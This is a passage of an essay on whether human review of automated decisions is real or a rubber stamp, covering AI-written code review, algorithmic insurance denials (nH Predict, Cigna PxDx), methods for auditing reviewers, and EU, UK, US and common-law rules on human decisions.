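Software companies keep unusually good records of what happens to review when volume rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. The company counts output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them into its product. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored.

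The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers with twice the load seem unlikely to read everything as closely as they used to, though a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

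The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence about the quality of review. Suppose 5 per cent of changes used to be wrong and reviewers caught 40 per cent of the errors, so that 3 per cent of changes went through with an error. If AI tools reduced the errors to 4 per cent and reviewers caught only 25 per cent of them, 3 per cent of changes would still go through with an error. The failure rate would be the same, even though reviewers had become much worse at finding errors.

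The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch. A company undoes a change only when somebody notices a serious problem, so the figure leaves out undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because a lenient reviewer would merge nearly everything.

Some evidence suggests that people do not rubber-stamp AI-written code. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored received about 9 per cent more human comments than the others and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four out of five AI agents received more comments than those from people, although reviewers merged them faster.

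Other studies are less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use than for the rest. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46 per cent for the others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people produced together with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. So reviewers may well give an AI-written change as much attention as any other once they open it, but they have less attention to give each change and never open some.

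### The predicted discharge date

An employer can also reward reviewers for agreeing with the automated decision. The best-documented allegations of this concern nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. Its owner, NaviHealth, manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a medical news outlet, investigated the tool in a 2023 series, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces.

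One of their cases involved Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars.

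A case manager, often a therapist or nurse, first enters the patient's diagnosis and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs with eating. The algorithm compares the patient with a database of six million earlier patients and produces a length of stay and a discharge date. The case manager gathers the medical records and either asks for more time or recommends that payment stop. A doctor, whom NaviHealth calls a physician medical reviewer, makes the final decision.

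UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that case managers had a 2022 target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted, and a 2023 target of less than 1 per cent. The company added up the days across each case manager's patients, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days in 2023. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the case manager could meet her target only if the other nine left more than four days early in total.

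She would often miss the target even if the algorithm were right on average. Suppose she has 27 patients, the algorithm predicts 17 days for each, and their real needs vary around that figure with a standard deviation of eight days. The predicted total for any 27 patients will typically be about 9 per cent too high or too low. If she gave every patient the right stay, she would exceed the limit about 46 per cent of the time.

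One case manager who spoke to STAT had a caseload of 27, which had recently reached 40 in a week. The case manager said it was impossible to do everything properly for that many people.

Former staff also said that managers questioned them when they tried to extend a stay past the predicted date, and that those who did so repeatedly could face questions about whether they needed retraining. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, a training document instructed case managers to say that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late.

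Such questioning can stop a reviewer from objecting even when she is fairly sure that the system is wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a patient needs to stay longer than the algorithm recommends. If her manager criticises every extension that proves unnecessary and never examines the discharges, she faces a 30 per cent risk of criticism if she asks for an extension and none if she follows the algorithm.

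NaviHealth's rules on admissions gave its front-line staff even less room to disagree. Until November 2023, they could not approve rehabilitation for most patients who already lived in nursing homes, and had to send those requests to a doctor. Two employees said the doctors nearly always refused. NaviHealth rejected that description and said these cases needed a doctor's expertise, but it also said it did not know its own denial rates.

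### The insurer's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth said that NaviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor encourages staff to do so. It said that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria, and that NaviHealth uses the prediction only as a guide to what care a patient may need. A spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was one of several performance measures and that managers did not apply it to individual patients.

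The reply has some merit. The reported targets applied to case managers, and the stories do not show that doctors had them too. Much of the evidence about discipline comes from a handful of former employees, at least one of whom had lost her job. But a doctor's signature protects a patient only if the doctor looks at something other than the prediction. In Walter's case, the medical director cited the prediction itself. In 2021, when staff complained that one doctor kept overruling their requests for more care, a supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of this complaint and that it trains its doctors to read the whole file.

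Even a doctor who reads the whole file depends on the person who put it together. If a case manager with a target to meet leaves out a therapist's doubts, the doctor may in good faith find nothing to support a longer stay.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of their seven claims, including one for insurance bad faith, because federal Medicare law displaces the state laws behind them. The two surviving claims concern the insurance contract, which said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The families say an algorithm made those decisions. According to the order, UnitedHealth denies any use of nH Predict. Given what NaviHealth told STAT, this presumably means any use in deciding coverage.

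The judge had to assume at that stage that the families' allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish that they are. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting the families' requests at least partly in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that the documents concern, among other things, whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement. The documents could matter a great deal because there is little public evidence of what the doctors did with the tool's predictions.

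In May, magistrate judge Elkins set the case's timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. UnitedHealth has asked permission to add a defence based on the rates it files with regulators. In August, the families opposed the request in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that it came more than a year too late.

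### Approval in batches

Cigna, another large US insurer, faces a lawsuit over PxDx, a system that checks whether the company accepts the tests and treatments on a claim for the diagnosis given. When it does not, a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. The plaintiffs allege a similar rate of about one denial a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

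Cigna says that PxDx checks the codes on common, inexpensive procedures to pay doctors faster, and that nobody goes without care because the check comes after treatment. This differs from nH Predict, where a refusal can end treatment that a patient still needs. But the patient may have to pay the bill, and Cigna's answer does not explain what the reviewing doctors contribute. A doctor would average 1.2 seconds per refusal if he looked at a list for one minute and signed fifty refusals together. If the matching rule is correct, he doesn't need to do more, but his signature adds nothing. If a clinic entered the wrong code, or had a good reason for an unusual test, he would have to open the patient's record to find out.

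*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them represent three million people.

### Telling review from its appearance

Auditors often look first at the share of outputs that reviewers override. A rate near zero can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, or that the system is good and leaves even an excellent reviewer little to override. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 outputs and override 100 of them. Office A has an accurate system and attentive officers, while Office B has a poor system and officers who approve almost everything.

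| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 80 | 90 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 20 | 10 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Errors after review | 40 | 920 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | about 80 | about 9 |
| Wrong approvals in a random sample of 500 | about 1 | about 46 |

Both offices have an override rate of 1 per cent, but B ends up with 23 times as many errors. A high rate would not prove that the officers were doing their job either. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed most of the predictions they saw and ended up slightly less accurate. If an agency demanded a minimum number of overrides, its officers could meet the quota by changing outputs at random.

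Planting errors immediately distinguishes the two offices, because one catches 80 of them and the other catches 9. But the test does not show how many real errors each system makes.

To estimate how many errors remain, the agency can have other officers decide a random sample of approved cases again, without seeing the system's output or the first decision. In a sample of 500 approvals from each office, officers who never made mistakes would disagree with about 1 at Office A and 46 at Office B. If they got 3 per cent of cases wrong, they would disagree with about 16 and 58, and someone would have to check the evidence to settle each disagreement. The agency should also sample the overrides, and give the second officers original evidence, such as payslips, so that they do not repeat a mistake in the file.

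Time records are relatively easy to collect, and they can prove that a review did not happen. If nobody can open and read a payslip in less than a minute, an officer who approved a file in five seconds did not read one. A long time proves little, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead. An officer who spends five seconds on each of 90 files and ten minutes on each of ten others has the same average, about 65 seconds, as one who spends 65 seconds on every file. The agency would need the time spent on each file and a log of which documents the officer opened. It could then check whether the 90 quick approvals contained more errors than the other ten. If they did not, the officer may have known which files needed more work.

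Successful appeals are a poor guide to how many decisions are wrong, although critics of a system often cite them. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be far lower than 90 per cent. The families also allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the last stages of appeal to avoid a final ruling. If so, some reversals reflect the company's tactics and not a judgement that the denial was wrong.

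Reversals can still give a rough minimum for the number of wrong decisions when enough people appeal. The same newsletter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of those denials, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed at least 300,000 denials, or nearly a tenth of the total.

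### The moral crumple zone

When an approved error is discovered, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame because his name is on the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for a failure he had little control over. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the early blame, although an indicator light had led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

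A reviewer's manager may therefore criticise him for departing from the system, and outsiders may criticise him for following it if a failure later becomes public. Criticism from his manager comes much more often, so it will probably influence his daily decisions more.

At NaviHealth, Lynch told angry families she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. UnitedHealth also says its doctors decide. If a court found the denials were wrong, the doctors who signed them would be the obvious people to blame. Whether that would be fair depends on facts not yet public, such as how many files they had to decide in a day and what happened to doctors who disagreed with the prediction.

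Not everyone who approves an error is in a moral crumple zone. The FBI examiners who matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint had time, expertise and the power to say no, and part of the print visibly did not fit, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible. The officer with 300 files a day, however, cannot check 195 of them. If 5 per cent of the outputs are wrong, about ten of those 195 files contain an error, and he has no way to know which ten. He could have refused to sign the unchecked files, and perhaps he should have told his manager that he had not read them. But the manager who set the number of files could have prevented all ten errors from passing unread by hiring more officers or asking for fewer decisions.

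## When does the law treat a person's approval as a human decision?

An organisation that says its reviewer made a decision is often making a legal claim as well as shifting the blame. EU law generally forbids a computer from deciding alone on something as serious as a person's income. Where the law does allow this, the organisation must give the person extra information and usually a chance to have somebody look at the case. Those duties do not apply if a person really made the decision. Other laws give a power to a particular official, and a decision that the official did not really make can be unlawful even if no computer was involved. An officer's five-second approval can therefore be very valuable to an agency, if a court accepts it as a decision.

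### Article 22 and the token gesture

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

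An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The organisation must also tell people that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

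European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 require human oversight to be meaningful and not just a "token gesture", because an organisation could easily avoid the article if any click by an employee counted as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 adds that reviewers must actually overrule the system when a case warrants it.

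Suppose the claimant with the double-counted wages lived in an EU country with a benefit like Universal Credit. The table applies the guidelines to four things the officer might have done.

| What the officer did | Human decision under Article 22? | Right outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the recommendation without opening the file | Almost certainly not | No |
| Added up the two false entries and approved | Doubtful | No |
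| Read the payslip and overrode the match | Yes | Yes |
| Misread the payslip as £90 and overrode the match | Yes | No |

The officer who added up the entries did some work and may have had full authority to disagree. But he looked only at the system's figures and not at the payslip, which was also relevant. A court that followed the guidelines strictly would probably call his decision automated, but a court that asked only whether a person had examined the file might not.

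Article 22 does not cover the mistake of the officer who misread the payslip, because he still made a real decision. The claimant would have to rely on other rules, such as the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Even a claimant whose officer opened nothing would not automatically get her benefit back. If no exception applied, the decision would be unlawful. If national law authorised automated decisions, she would depend on the safeguards in that law, which might include a human review. The second officer could still make the same mistake of adding £900 to £900.

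### When the score is itself the decision

The system's output and the officer's approval may come from different organisations. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute involving a German credit information agency, SCHUFA. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

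The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if a score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It also relied on evidence that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*).

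A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore does not necessarily make it a human decision. The ruling matters for upstream errors because it places legal duties on the organisation where the error may have arisen. If a separate agency ran the data match, and the benefits office nearly always followed the match's recommendation to stop payments, the match itself could count as the decision. The agency would then have to give the claimant meaningful information about its method. She might learn that the method treats two names as two employers, which the officer who stopped her payments may not have known.

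As Mondaq points out, the Court left open how strongly a third party must rely on a score. How often the third party follows the score cannot settle this, just as an override rate cannot show whether a review is real. Officers who accept nearly every recommendation to stop a payment may have found independent grounds in the claimants' payslips. They would then have stopped the same payments without the recommendations, so it seems wrong to say they drew strongly on them.

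### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's reviewers had done enough for their decisions to count as human. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software with dozens of rules looked for signs of fraud, and Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required the staff to examine other facts as well as the software's findings, so the written procedure looked much like what the regulators wanted.

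The court nevertheless held that three of the four decisions were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced them, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown that its checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of staff talking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to remove him permanently.

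The decision about the fourth driver was different because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Expecting Uber to provide the evidence was sensible, since a driver cannot know what happened in an office in Kraków. But an interview is imperfect evidence that a person made a real decision, because the employee who listens to the driver may have no power to restore the account. A reviewer can also make a real decision without meeting the people affected. Allegheny's call screeners often corrected for wrong risk scores before anyone had visited the family. A record of what the reviewer examined, which an agency also needs to detect rubber-stamping, would be better evidence than a record that a conversation took place.

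The ruling also gave the three drivers a right to information about how Uber had reached its decisions. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets about its fraud detection, but the court held that trade secrets did not justify refusing the requests altogether. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union, ADCU, said the resulting penalties came to €584,000.

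### The €825 million fine

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French data protection authority, passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

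*Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes a decision covering the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the authority found, permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that no person assessed these cases before the drivers lost their income. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and said that Uber had since stopped both violations.

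Uber disputes part of this account. A spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber had appealed by early November 2026, so the findings may change (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026).

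The 2023 ruling is a better guide than the fine to how careful a review has to be, because in the fine's case the authority found that there had been no review. But the fine is relevant to when a review should happen. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. Letting a driver complain afterwards may be a necessary safeguard where the law permits an automated decision, but it doesn't turn the suspension into a human decision or compensate him for the days he could not work. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a compensation claim on the drivers' behalf.

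### Allowing the automated decision instead

UK law has moved towards accepting automated decisions as long as people can challenge them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Mills and Reeve explain that organisations may now base such decisions on their own legitimate interests, which they may not do in the EU. They must still tell people about the decision and offer a way to contest it that includes human review. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

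This law would apply to the claimant with the double-counted wages because she receives a UK benefit. If the officer approved the match without reading it, his approval would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The decision might still be lawful, but the department would have to tell her about the automation and let her obtain a human review under the Act. If the department persuaded a court that the officer had been meaningfully involved, she would lose those rights, though she could still ask for the ordinary reconsideration of a benefit decision.

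A right to request human intervention after an automated decision helps only those who use it. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had this right. Sargeant and colleagues argue more generally that the law treats meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard, and that the legal framework may itself be inadequate if reviewers lack the training, time or information to provide it.

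The EU may also relax its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The new text would make clear that a company can decide by automation alone even if a person could have made the decision. This was still a proposal in August 2026, according to PPC Land.

If the change becomes law, a company like Uber would have less reason to employ people mainly to make its decisions look human. It could rely openly on the contract exception and offer drivers a review afterwards, so drivers would at least know what had happened to them. But nobody would look for a mistake by the system until the driver had lost his income.

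### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer, because a human decision falls outside it. Duties under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, depend mainly on what a system is for. National Law Review notes that a system for recruitment or performance evaluation may count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. That person's formal approval does not remove the duties, which apply to such systems from 2 December 2027.

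Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand the output and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

The provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness when the bias arises in the deployer's office, where managers decide how many files each officer handles. For example, a provider could put a clear warning on every screen but have no influence over an employer who demands 300 decisions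 a day.

Awareness may not achieve much. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment had been warned that the AI could lead them to discriminate, but the AI still affected their choices. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because to prove automation bias, a regulator needs to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and often nobody can establish that.

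Article 14 may not cover the double-counted wages, because a program that only adds up payroll entries under rules a person wrote may not count as AI under the Act. Article 22 could still apply, because it depends on how the decision affects the person, not on the kind of software.

### Individual review of insurance denials

Some US states regulate one kind of decision rather than automated decisions in general. Under Arizona's HB 2175, enacted in 2025, a medical director must individually review each health insurer's refusal of care as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

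This rule is more specific than Article 22 because it sets out what the doctor has to do. A doctor who signed fifty refusals together from a list would not have reviewed any of them individually. The rule also applies to recommendations from people, so a doctor could not simply adopt the view of a case manager who was trying to meet a target.

But the word "solely" leaves a familiar gap, because a doctor who glanced at a patient's chart and then followed the algorithm could say he relied on both. State rules also may not apply to every insurer. In the UnitedHealth case, federal Medicare law displaced most of the families' state-law claims, and it might also displace a state law like Arizona's if a Medicare Advantage patient relied on it.

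In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) asks whether an algorithm that recommends decisions on unemployment benefits could bind the staff who decide claims. If it does, a US federal agency may have to adopt the algorithm as a formal rule, which requires publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Guidance does not require those steps, so the agency has a reason to say that its staff are free to disagree with the software, even if they almost never do.

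Haim doubts that courts can police this well, because they see only occasional cases and concentrate on individual errors, while an algorithm affects decisions throughout an agency. He expects more from an agency's own rules and quality checks. That may be right for agencies that want to find their errors, but Robodebt continued for years after tribunals began rejecting its method.

### Fettering and delegating a decision

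Long before benefits offices were automated, courts in common-law countries had rules against officials who did not really decide. An official with discretion must not fetter it by binding himself in advance so that he no longer considers the case in front of him. He also generally may not delegate the decision to someone the law has not authorised to make it.

An English case from 1970, *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, involved both problems. The housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court overturned the refusal because, although the housing minister had signed it, his policy had in effect given the decision to the agriculture minister. An agency that told its officers always to follow a computer's recommendation would be in much the same position.

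Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) cite *Lavender* in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, which considers how English law might respond to automation bias. They suggest that an official who follows an automated prompt without reflection may be fettering his discretion. He may also have failed to take account of relevant considerations, or breached the duty of inquiry, which requires officials to learn enough about the facts. When they wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

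Fettering fits the double-counted wages poorly, because whether the claimant earns £900 or £1,800 is a question of fact and the officer has no discretion to choose between the figures. The claimant's best argument depends on what evidence the officer had. If she had sent her payslip and he ignored it, he failed to consider something relevant. If she had not sent it, she could argue that he should have asked for it, but courts usually let officials decide how much to investigate unless their choice was unreasonable. Two employers with nearly the same name and identical wages would strengthen her case.

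She could win either argument without proving why the officer had missed the error. Kazim and Tomlinson expect claims to be much more difficult when they depend on automation bias itself, for example when officials refuse every application that a triage system marks as high-risk. A court would have to decide whether the officials relied too heavily on the rating or the applications were weak. The evidence would probably come from data on many decisions, which the agency may not have collected or published.

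Psychological research does not settle whether a particular officer was influenced by automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments, with 2,854 participants, in which people were no more likely to follow a prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert. In the third experiment, the participants were civil servants and were less likely to follow the algorithm, possibly because a scandal over a system that flagged benefit claimants partly by nationality had recently been in the news. Automation bias is common enough for a court to take seriously, but the court cannot presume that a particular officer had it.

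### Judgments written by a machine

Judges also have to make their own decisions. At the end of July 2026, a South African court considered what would follow if a judge had left the work to AI. ITWeb reports that in the case, *FJL v TGO*, parents disagreed about whether to move their two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ruled for the mother, who wanted them to stay. When the father sought permission to appeal, the acting judge ordered that the children stay there in the meantime. Three judges heard an urgent appeal against that order, and all sided with the mother.

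One of the three, Justice Ingrid Opperman, also examined the acting judge's judgment, which contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a case that did not exist. She thought the most plausible explanation for at least the invented case was that an AI system had made it up. But she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, and the court sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council to investigate possible misconduct.

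Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives people the right to have a court decide their legal disputes in a fair public hearing. Opperman reasoned that if "the true decision-maker was a machine", the judgment would have violated that right. This would be so even if the machine had reached the right answer, because the parents would still not have received a decision from a judge.

An invented case in a judgment is strong evidence that the judge did not check the reference, but weaker evidence that he did not decide the dispute. He might have heard the parents, reached a decision and then asked an AI system to write up his reasons, or he might have given it the papers and signed what it produced. The same false citation could appear either way, but only in the second scenario would the AI system have made the decision.

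South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal applied this distinction to a human assistant in an earlier case. An arbitrator's assistant had written the first draft of an award, and the losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The court rejected the complaint, partly because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role. It asked "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The arbitrator had told the assistant his view of the dispute before the drafting began, and then substantially changed the draft.

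That order of work also gives some protection against anchoring. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered a service for low-value construction disputes that reverses the order. An AI system summarises the parties' submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the system drafts an award for a trained human arbitrator to review and finalise. The parties consent to this, so they have little ground to object to the system's involvement. But they depend on the arbitrator to correct any errors in the draft, and the arbitrator reads the draft's conclusion before reaching their own.

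## When does a fair second decision repair an unfair first one?

An arbitrator or officer may decide a case independently after somebody else has already decided it unfairly. Long before decisions were automated, courts had to determine when a fair second decision repairs an unfair first one, because trade unions, sports clubs and employers sometimes judged people unfairly and then gave them a proper appeal.

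In *Leary v National Union of Vehicle Builders* (1971), a case about a man's union membership, the English judge Megarry J held that a fair appeal generally cannot cure an unfair trial. One can defend the rule with a simple calculation. Suppose a fair hearing goes against an innocent member one time in five, and the appeal panel's mistakes are unrelated to the first panel's. With two fair hearings, 4 per cent of innocent members would be expelled. If the first hearing is so unfair that it always goes against the member, 20 per cent would be expelled despite a fair appeal.

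The rule also has a drawback. A union that has just held a careful appeal must start again, even if the panel heard everything the member had to say and would plainly reach the same decision.

### Three kinds of case

Eight years later the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from New South Wales, found Megarry's rule too broad. *Calvin v Carr* (1979) concerned a decision by the stewards of the Australian Jockey Club. Lord Wilberforce said no absolute rule was possible and described three kinds of case.

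If the organisation's rules provide for a complete rehearing on appeal, the second decision normally replaces the first. If a person has a right to a fair hearing at both stages, a fair appeal does not repair an unfair first hearing. Lord Wilberforce thought *Leary* was a case of this kind. In cases between these extremes, a court has to ask whether there has been "a fair result reached by fair methods".

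His reason for the middle group was that people who join an organisation should be taken to have consented to a decision that is fair in the end, even if it began badly. That makes sense for racing, but it is a poor reason for treating a benefit claimant the same way, because she did not join anything and has no other welfare agency to go to.

Lord Wilberforce also listed appeals that would not cure an unfair first hearing. The first defect may be so flagrant, and its consequences so severe, that even a perfect appeal cannot produce a just result. The appeal may suffer from the same defect as the original hearing. The panel may have made up its mind in advance, or it may lack the means to investigate, for example because it has only a transcript of what the first body heard. An officer who reconsiders a benefit decision using only the file that the system produced is in much the same position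 as a panel with only a transcript.

Lord Wilberforce rejected the argument that an unfair decision is void, in the sense that it never legally existed, and so leaves nothing to appeal against. He called that view "wholly unreal", because a decision can have effects until a court or other competent body sets it aside. For example, a claimant's payments may stop.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further the same year, in *Harelkin v University of Regina*. A university committee upheld an order that a student leave his course, after hearing the university's side but not his. He could have appealed to a committee of the university's senate, but he went to court instead. By four votes to three, the judges refused to help him because the senate committee could have given him a proper hearing. This is harder to defend than *Calvin v Carr*, where the appeal had already been held and the judges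 could examine how it had gone.

### What a full rehearing can do

The case for a cure is strongest when a court can decide everything again on appeal. In *Lloyd v McMahon* (1987), a district auditor ordered councillors to repay £106,103 that he said their wilful misconduct had cost the council. They complained that his procedure was unfair. The law let the court hearing their appeal confirm the auditor's decision, quash it or make any decision he could have made, and the court's rules let it rehear the whole case.

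The House of Lords held that the court could therefore examine the merits. Lord Bridge thought that once a court had held a full hearing and found the order justified, it would be wrong to quash the order because of an earlier defect. The judges heard the case and decided it themselves, so they did not have to guess what a fair auditor would have decided, as they would have if they had excused the error as harmless.

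Lord Templeman pointed out that the answer would change if the court could consider only questions of law, or had to rely on the first body's findings of fact. A judge who must accept that a claimant earns £1,800 a month can apply the law correctly and still take away her benefit. Lord Templeman and Lord Keith also accepted that some defects could be so damaging that a court should quash the decision anyway.

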